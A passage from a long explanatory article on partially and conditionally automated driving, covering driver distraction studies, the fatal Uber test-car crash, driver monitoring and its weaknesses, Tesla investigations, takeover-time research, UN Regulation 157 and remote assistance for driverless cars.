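| A: original software | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B: steadier lane centering | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C: stronger warnings too | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in Groups A and B were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they were distracted more than three times as often as before. Drivers in Group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start, even though they had the most insistent warnings.

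These results are weaker than the percentages suggest. Group B's figure of 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people. When the table's figures are weighted by hours driven, group A was distracted for about 11% of its time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and for group B both figures are between 10% and 12%. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) nevertheless reported that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist. The evidence for more distraction therefore comes from group C and from the change over the month.

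For group C, the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways, and the training emphasized the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had been trained with an emphasis on its limits. That difference may have mattered as much as Volvo's software, but the study can't separate their effects.

An earlier IIHS experiment suggested the opposite (Loveday, 2021, *IIHS*). A car with a large pink teddy bear attached repeatedly passed the participants. Drivers who were used to partial automation and had it switched on were the most likely to remember the bear. They may have had more attention for their surroundings because they were relieved of steering. However, the bear was conspicuous, and the participants knew that researchers were studying them.

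Drivers' beliefs about partial automation differ greatly between systems. In an IIHS survey of regular users, 53% of GM Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users, according to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022). IIHS suspected that design and marketing were partly responsible. The three makes may also attract different kinds of buyers.

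### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

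| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and begins a planned one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The car starts to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

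Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of Herzberg's previous movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because the software produced many false alarms, and an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber therefore relied on the supervisor to respond in an emergency.

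Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for most of the final six seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Schoettle's figures for dry roads support this. At about 44 mph, a driver with a 1.6-second reaction time needs 56 meters to stop, 31 before braking and 25 while braking. Typical low beams show a pedestrian at about 75 meters, which leaves roughly one second to spare.

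Uber had made inattention more likely by cutting the number of people in each test car from two to one some months before the crash. A camera filmed the supervisors, but managers seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of safeguards against complacency among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

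### How a car checks whether the driver is attentive

A driver monitoring system measures the driver's behavior, compares it with a limit, and responds when the driver exceeds it. The simplest systems use a torque sensor in the steering column to detect slight turns of the wheel. Others electrically detect the touch of a hand. The most direct method uses a camera, often with infrared light for night driving, to track the driver's head or eyes.

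In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) documented the warnings in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which then relied on torque alone.

| Stage | On the display | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small gray hands on a wheel, flashing blue light | None | Continues |
| 2 | Small red hands, faster flashing | One short tone | Continues |
| 3 | Small red hands, still faster flashing | Two short tones | Continues |
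| 4 | Large red hands in the center | Continuous tone | Slows down, and blocks Autopilot for the rest of the drive |

The car could skip early warning stages, depending on the traffic and the driver's behavior. Designers start with gentle warnings because a sudden loud alarm can annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. They add sound later because a driver who is looking away will not see an icon.

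Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove Teslas for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of those with the same driver. Drivers usually responded to a first warning within about three seconds by nudging the wheel.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage warnings per thousand miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Video recordings showed that drivers became less attentive around the warnings. They looked away more, did more unrelated things and more often had both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant, so if Tesla had judged its safeguard by escalations alone, attention would have seemed to be improving.

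Mueller and colleagues still found this somewhat encouraging, because drivers who adapt so quickly to a poor rule might adapt to a better one. The effect on safety is less certain. Short lapses are less dangerous than long ones, but if they come often enough, the driver may never have time between them to rebuild an accurate picture of the traffic.

### Ways around the monitoring

A torque sensor can give false alarms and can also be fooled. In the Tesla study, about half of the warnings went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel but were holding it too still. A weight hung on one side of the wheel can make the sensor register a driver's hand. In 2018 NHTSA ordered the seller of one such weight, the "Autopilot Buddy," to stop selling it for use on public roads. A touch sensor avoids the false alarms but can't detect whether the driver's other hand is holding a phone.

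Cameras are better because drivers need to see hazards before they can respond. But glare, sunglasses or a low hat can hide the eyes, and an owner can cover the lens. A driver can also look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and Mueller and colleagues noted that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking.

The time limit is a compromise too. A car at 110 km/h (68 mph) travels about 150 meters in five seconds. A two-second limit would catch more lapses but also interrupt drivers who were checking a mirror or a junction, and annoyed drivers look for ways to defeat the system or stop using it.

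In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards against blocked cameras, sunglasses and hats. He cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026 (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). In November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported dozens of cases in the United States and Canada.

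Videos of drivers asleep in partially automated cars are poor evidence of how common this is. People post what is striking, some clips may be staged, and nobody knows how much ordinary driving went unfilmed. People also fall asleep in cars without automation, although those cars soon leave their lanes. But in each genuine video, the monitoring system had not yet woken the driver or stopped the car.

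### Ten years of Tesla investigations

The first widely reported death in a car on Autopilot happened in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla drove into the side of a truck. NHTSA closed its investigation the next January without finding a defect. By then Tesla had added a lockout for drivers who ignored warnings. Brookings' *Semi-autonomous vehicles must watch the road and the driver* repeated NHTSA's figure that Tesla's crash rate fell 40% after the company introduced automatic steering, from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles. But in 2019 the statistician Randy Whitfield obtained the data and found that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records. Among those with complete records, the crash rate had risen.

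NHTSA opened a broader investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States, to strengthen the warnings through a software update. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it reported that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before 59 of 109 crashes it had examined closely. That is long enough for an attentive driver to brake, so these crashes are strong evidence of failed supervision. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because some of the fix was optional and owners could reverse it.

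Two later investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets but still requires supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it moved its inquiry into FSD's performance in poor visibility, which covers 3.2 million cars, to the more intensive stage that can precede a recall.

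Crashes in poor visibility can involve failed warnings as well as careless drivers. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting.

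In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that they had to intervene or that the cameras were impaired. The agency asked Tesla how much time passes between the first obstruction, its detection, the warning and the system switching off. When the system fails without warning, a driver watching the road may see a car that seems to be driving normally and have no reason to take over. Monitoring the driver's eyes can't fix such a silent failure.

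More deaths followed in 2026. In June, NHTSA opened a special investigation after a Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The agency had by then opened nearly 50 such investigations into Teslas since 2016 (*Tesla crash under investigation in US*, The Straits Times, 2026). In September, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths involving Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more cases.

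Knowing that the automation was on does not establish what caused a crash, because the driver may have been asleep, misled by the car, or pressing the accelerator. Tesla has redacted its explanations in federal crash reports, so outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. These cases also don't provide a crash rate.

### Ratings and legal requirements

IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in March 2024. To earn the top rating of "good," a system had to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, slow the car if the driver did not respond, and then lock the driver out of the automation. It also had to be unavailable if the driver was unbelted. Of 14 systems, IIHS rated 11 "poor," two "marginal," one, from Lexus, "acceptable," and none "good." Several carmakers have changed their systems since then. The ratings measure whether a car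 has the safeguards IIHS considers sensible, and no study has yet shown that cars with higher ratings crash less.

European rules are more specific than American ones. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns a distracted driver, whether or not the car has any automation. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come once the driver has looked down for about three and a half seconds. A separate United Nations regulation on partial automation requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, prompt a driver who has looked away for five seconds to look back, and escalate if the driver doesn't. If the driver persistently fails to respond, the car must disable the automation for the rest of the trip.

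A rule's effect depends on how well authorities test compliance. Tesla's FSD has European approval, but the company asked the authorities to keep its safety file sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Independent researchers therefore can't check the evidence that FSD's driver monitoring works.

The United States has no comparable federal standard for monitoring drivers who use partial automation. NHTSA relies on crash reports, defect investigations and recalls, so it mostly acts after a system is in many cars. The 2023 recall came more than seven years after the 2016 death.

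### Better shared driving, or no driver

One response is to keep the driver and design the car around the driver's weaknesses. Fridman (2018), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, argued that driving is very hard, that people are very good at it, and that engineers had given up on collaboration between driver and car too soon. He advised them to "solve the human-robot interaction problem perfectly and the perception-control problem imperfectly." He listed 15 technologies, such as mapping and scene perception. A driverless car needs exceptional performance in 11 of them if it uses them all, because it has to handle the rarest situations itself. A car that shares control with its driver needs only good performance in those 11, but it needs exceptional performance in the four that concern the driver: sensing, communication, collaboration and personalization.

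Fridman's prototype estimated the driver's gaze, activity and mental load 30 times a second. It combined these estimates with the risk outside the car, so a glance at a phone mattered more when a pedestrian was near. It also displayed what its software had and had not recognized, on the theory that drivers supervise better when they know a system's weaknesses. Such a car could be useful on almost any road long before anyone could build a driverless car that works on all of them.

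He proposed the design without a trial showing that people supervised it better. A survey of 1,260 owners gives some support to one part of it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reported that owners whose systems let them steer without switching the automation off said they were more willing to step in when a situation looked difficult. This fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who keep part of the task understand more of what is happening. But the survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and the Volvo drivers became distracted even though their system also accepted some steering.

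Before it became Waymo, Google's car project lent employees cars with a highway driving system, told them to watch the road, and filmed them. The company later described one person who turned around at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat. Others put on makeup or used their phones, and one fell asleep. The volunteers knew about the cameras and had promised to pay attention. Google concluded that it should not sell a system that needed supervision, and chose to remove the driver's role.

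The crash record favors Waymo's approach in the areas where its cars operate, while partial automation has shown no clear benefit beyond that of emergency braking. But Waymo's approach is expensive, geographically limited, and still requires remote staff. The supervision problem also remains during development, because companies have to test unfinished software with someone in the driver's seat. Uber was trying to build a driverless car when its test vehicle killed Herzberg.

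In terms of the earlier equation, Fridman wants to reduce m, the share of mistakes the driver misses, while Waymo wants to reduce f until nobody needs to catch the mistakes. So far, carmakers have found m hard to reduce. With the most common safeguards, drivers have learned to satisfy a sensor. Cameras that track drivers' eyes are better, but they have not been proven to reduce crashes. The case for Fridman's approach would be much stronger if a large trial showed that drivers with good gaze monitoring stayed attentive for a year rather than a month.

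Engineers can also reverse the roles so that the person drives and the computer monitors for mistakes, which keeps the driver practiced and involved. Automatic emergency braking works this way, and its safety benefit is well established.

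## How a car hands control back to its driver

Conditional automation (Level 3) avoids the problem of inattentive supervision by letting the driver stop watching the road. But the driver must still take over when the car reaches its limits, and a driver who has been reading knows little about the surrounding traffic.

### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a car is driving itself along a highway while its driver writes an email. The software detects roadworks ahead, where the lane markings disappear, and issues a takeover request. A symbol lights up, a tone sounds, and the seat or belt may vibrate. The car keeps driving while the driver looks up, works out what is happening, puts down anything in hand, grips the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. Only then can the driver steer or brake, and the first movements may be clumsy.

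If the driver does nothing, the car performs a minimal risk maneuver. In the simplest version, it switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop in its lane. A more capable car moves to the shoulder first. Stopping on a highway is dangerous, so the maneuver is a last resort.

Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which researchers often define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time budget runs from the request to the moment the driver must be in control. A driver can take over within the budget and still drive badly, so researchers also measure takeover quality, for example by how hard the driver brakes or how far the car wanders in its lane.

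There is no standard measure of how well a driver takes back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and identified 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, some researchers count a takeover as good if the car never came within a few seconds of a collision, but a driver can achieve that by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind.

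### Average takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry. The standard deviation and range describe differences between group averages, and individual drivers vary more.

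Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each circumstance both by comparing conditions within the same experiment and by fitting a statistical model to all 520 averages. The model's baseline estimate is 2.15 seconds, for a Level 3 driver who is looking at something that is not handheld, hears the request, and faces an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider.

| Change in circumstances | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
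|---|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Other traffic to take into account | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| More time available (a longer budget, or low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Looking at a screen or page that is not handheld | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |

Tasks that involved only listening or thinking had no significant effect on average takeover time. Holding a phone has a larger effect because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore advised against handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent, and suggested mounted displays instead. They found no consistent effect of age.

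Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average to take over in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, because people with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. A faster takeover is not always safer, since several of the studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### Designing for slow drivers

Takeover times have a long tail, so many drivers need much more time than the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Suppose the individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for measurements with a long tail of high values. The share of drivers who would respond too late is then:

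- with a budget of 3.61 seconds, the average: 41%
- with a budget of 7 seconds: 5%
- with a budget of 10 seconds: 0.8%

Even with the ten-second budget, a fleet that issued 100,000 takeover requests a day would have about 800 late responses. The true figure could easily be higher, because the calculation leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep and published averages usually exclude participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe time budget from their data because crashes depend on the extreme cases.

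Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long this driver will take in this situation and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

From ten experiments, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total budget of 8.65 seconds. The buffer figure is less reliable than it looks because it partly reflects what the experimenters chose to test. In eight of the eleven experiments in their table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. In one experiment that directly varied the buffer from 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the minimum needed to keep collisions below the target rate.

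The time budget for a takeover might also be too long. Liang and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that takeovers get better and then slightly worse as the budget grows, because very early requests can seem like false alarms. The right length also depends on the driver. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds over 15.

### After the first movement

Drivers need time to return to normal driving after they take back the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 120 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometer in that time. Drivers' gaze also stayed unsettled for some time when the automation switched off because they had been looking away, and was steadier when it switched off at regular, predictable intervals.

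Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues found a similar delay in Germany. Most of their heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation within about 8 seconds, but took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer. They were in control of the car before they knew how fast it was going or what was beside them. Many of the mistakes probably happen during this period, but we can learn little about it from an average takeover time of under three seconds.

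### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rule for Level 3 cars, *UN Regulation No. 157*, took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It applies on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended text (2023) allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk maneuver.

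The regulation sets these requirements for a handover:

- If the car can know about a limit in advance, such as its highway exit, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds.
- If the limit is unexpected, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, it must issue the request when it detects the problem.
- Any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else must switch off at once.
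- The warning must include something the driver can feel, and must intensify within 4 seconds.
- The car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimal risk maneuver, unless it has a severe fault.
- During that maneuver it should normally brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared.

The car must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as eye closure, head movement or use of the controls. The check detects a sleeping driver or an empty seat, but it does not show whether an awake driver is ready to take over, so someone absorbed in a film can pass.

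The table shows how far a car travels under these rules if it holds its speed until the maneuver begins. The stopping distance is v² ÷ (2 × 4), where v is the speed in meters per second.

| | 60 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 16.7 m/s | 33.3 m/s |
| Distance in 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time | 45.3 m | 90.7 m |
| Distance in the 10-second budget | 166.7 m | 333.3 m |
| Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | 34.7 m | 138.9 m |
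| Total if nobody responds | 201.4 m | 472.2 m |

At 120 km/h the car needs almost half a kilometer to hand control back, which is no problem for an exit on the map. But the lidar that Schoettle described in 2017 reached only about 200 meters, which a car at that speed covers in six seconds, so the driver could not get ten seconds' notice of an unexpected obstacle.

The regulation deals with this by making the car handle urgent hazards. The car must be able to stop on its own for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed. The driver takes over when the system reaches a limit that leaves time for a handover. Much of the laboratory research tests more urgent requests. Of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, 295 were highly urgent, meaning that a collision was at most eight seconds away or that the researchers had told people to react as fast as possible.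 Drivers of a car that meets the regulation should seldom face such a request, so these experiments are a better guide to what happens when the automation has missed something than to ordinary handovers.

Ten seconds is still well short of the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat's drivers needed to settle, and British officials questioned whether it was enough. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared method of checking them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

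### Adapting the request and predicting readiness

A car that could predict each driver's takeover time could give slow drivers more notice. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulator experiments on settings such a system might adjust. In one, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In the other, 29 people saw the takeover request either in their line of sight, as if on the windshield, or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. The participants typed text or searched for items on a screen while the simulated car drove through rural and urban areas. The researchers recorded their reactions, driving, eye movements and brain activity.

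Gomaa and colleagues recommend longer budgets and the windshield display for takeovers without a hazard in complex surroundings. For hazards in simple surroundings, they recommend shorter budgets and the lower display. The advice about hazards is hard to apply because the distance to the obstacle limits the budget a designer can choose. Both experiments measured reaction time only until the driver pressed a button on the wheel, which can happen before any steering. They also compared fixed settings, so neither tested a car that adapts them.

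The situation on the road may matter more than the driver's state of mind. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which each participant encountered a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash under three conditions: with no other task, during a conversation, and during a memory task. Sensors tracked heart rate, skin conductance and activity at the front of the brain. The type of hazard changed the driving more than the extra tasks did. Drivers' maneuvers around the pedestrian were longer and more variable than those around the crash. The body and brain measurements varied less predictably.

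This result fits the earlier finding that listening and thinking barely affect takeover time. It doesn't show that distraction is harmless, because drivers didn't hold a phone in either task. A longer maneuver also isn't necessarily worse, since a moving pedestrian may require more adjustment than a wreck.

Liang and colleagues compared the kinds of data a car could use to predict takeover time. They rated road and traffic conditions, data about the automation itself, and sensors in the wheel and pedals as widely validated. Heart-rate trackers and similar devices are still experimental and easily disturbed by noise. The review's table lists cameras that track the driver's gaze as "emerging," but its text describes them as ready to use. A car that predicts readiness from data about the driver alone would miss much of what determines how hard the takeover will be.

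### Simulators and real roads

Nearly all of these results come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. Takeovers on the road look faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the experiments. However, the drivers in those cases were almost certainly test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading email would take over.

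In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and colleagues compared how quickly drivers took back control in a simulator and on the road, with 26 drivers in the simulator and 12 in a Tesla on a public motorway. Neither group faced an emergency. Drivers generally took over faster on the road, but the two sets of results were strongly correlated. One likely reason they were slower in the simulator is that they were in no physical danger there.

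Drivers respond about a second faster the second time they are asked to take over, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through more than one condition. Someone who bought a Level 3 car and received no request for a month would be more like a first-time participant. Simulator experiments are therefore good evidence about what slows drivers down, but weaker evidence about how many seconds an owner will need. Carmakers have sold too few of these cars for owners' crash records to settle the question yet.

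### Why carmakers withdrew conditional automation

As of December 2026, no carmaker appears to offer Level 3 on a new private car in Europe or the United States. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Mercedes' Drive Pilot had been the only such system for personal cars in America, where it arrived in late 2023. The companies gave mainly commercial reasons for not offering Level 3.

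BMW's Level 3 option needed expensive lidar and worked only in slow traffic. Its Level 2 replacement allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, so drivers can use it on far more of a trip, but they have to watch the road again. The price was expected to fall from €6,000 to about €1,450, and BMW can sell the replacement in 60 countries, electrive reported. According to S&P Global (2026), the Level 3 option also regularly switched itself off, which disappointed customers, and BMW would return to Level 3 if it could make it profitable. Stellantis shelved its own Level 3 program in 2025.

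Mercedes' system reached 95 km/h in Germany, still well below normal motorway speeds. According to WardsAuto, the company is now working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (about 130 km/h), the maximum that Regulation 157 allows. A system that works at full highway speed would be much more useful than the systems that failed, but the car would also travel twice as far during the handover.

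### Sharing the steering wheel

Mercedes' Level 2 replacement lets the driver nudge the car through awkward situations while the system stays on (King, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*). This is a simple form of shared control, in which the person and the software act on the car at the same time. In 2003, NASA researchers compared shared control to riding a horse, which the rider can hold on a tight or loose rein.

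In shared steering, a motor turns the wheel toward the angle that the software has calculated, and the driver can feel it and push against it:

motor torque = K × (calculated angle − actual angle)

K sets how hard the driver has to push to overrule the software. When K is zero, the driver steers alone. In an abrupt handover, K drops to zero at once. A car with shared control could instead lower K over several seconds as the driver's grip and steering become steadier.

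Bastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues tested steering guidance on 32 people in a simulator in 2015. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the center of the lane than guidance that acted only after the car had strayed half a meter. When the researchers switched the guidance off without warning near the end of each drive, people who had been using continuous guidance briefly drove worse, while those who had been using the occasional kind did not. Even with their hands on the wheel, drivers had come to rely on continuous guidance, so reducing it gradually seems safer than switching it off suddenly.

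Shared steering can't replace the takeover request, because a driver who is typing has no hands on the wheel. It could help in the half minute after the driver's first movement, when steering is still unsteady, but only if the software can still determine where the car should go. If the car requested the takeover because the lane markings had disappeared, the motor might pull toward the wrong path while the driver was still looking for the right one. Shared steering is easier to use in partial automation, where the driver is already watching the road and can feel a mistake through the wheel.

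## How remote staff help driverless cars

A driverless car (Level 4) has nobody aboard to take over. When its software cannot interpret a scene, the car sends a request for help to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. Companies said little about these workers until 2026, when a US senator asked seven companies for details. Waymo's crash record reflects the work of its remote staff as well as its software.

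### Advice and direct control

California's new rules for automated vehicles legally distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a remote driver as anyone who does even part of the driving in real time. A remote assistant's role can include giving the car a new goal or alerting it to the need to stop safely. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, a remote driver has to spot the cyclist on a screen and brake over a radio link, while a remote assistant can leave this to the car.

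Senator Edward Markey's office published the seven companies' letters in a set that begins with *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The letters describe remote assistance in similar terms. For example, a car may reach a street where cones and a parked truck leave only a narrow gap. The car slows or stops and sends its camera images and a question to the operations center. At Waymo, software routes the question to an available agent with the right certification. The agent answers it or suggests a path around the obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data, then follows it, waits or rejects it. The agent is then available to help another car, which may be in a different city.

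According to Waymo's letter, agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and in most cases it resolves the question before the agent replies. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty. In one example Waymo has made public, an agent suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it.

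The problems that remote staff help with change as the software improves. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, about 90% of remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. Motional did not give the total number of sessions, so the percentages do not show how much less help its cars need.

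Remote staff also help after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. Moving a car after a crash can be dangerous, as Cruise's 2023 pedestrian crash showed.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

This table combines information from the companies' letters and their later replies to Markey's staff. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms), and does not include the time the person needs to think.

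| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Driver's license | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | US | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | US | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 to it | US, with a few exceptions for disability | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | US | No |
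| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | US, held for three years | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 (Philippines) | US or Philippine | Only at 2 mph, to clear a fast lane |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | US | No |

Tesla lets remote operators drive a car directly only as a last resort, and the car must be moving at 2 mph or less when they take over. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road, at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving, although as of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

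Remote assistants' schedules also vary by company. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at the desk. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, drew five main findings from the replies:

- No company would disclose how often its staff intervene.
- Only Waymo uses remote assistants overseas.
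- Only Waymo has a substantial share of assistants without a US license. The Philippine staff, about half of its total, hold local ones.
- Delays vary widely, and each company has in effect set its own limit.
- Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation casts doubt on this.

The refusal to disclose how often staff intervene is the most serious of these, because nobody outside the companies can judge how much the cars depend on people. A single rate would not be enough to judge this, because Waymo's total would count a check for litter and a path around a fire engine as one request each. More useful figures would be the number of requests per mile for each type of question, how often the answer was wrong, how often it changed what the car did, and how long the slowest answers took.

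The objection that overseas staff add delay is weaker. Waymo argued that network routes matter more than physical distance, noting that its two US centers have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the delay to the Philippines is still two-thirds longer. Both are right, but the difference is a tenth of a second in an exchange that takes several seconds. A better objection is that someone who learned to drive in Manila may not know the Texas rules for driving near a school bus. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local road rules, but it has not published a comparison of their accuracy with that of its American agents.

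All seven companies insist that the vehicle stays in control of the driving. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Zoox said its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with actual road conditions, even if the assistant's video was out of date.

### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading children on an undivided road. Texas officials counted at least 19 violations of this rule by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year and December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

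*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

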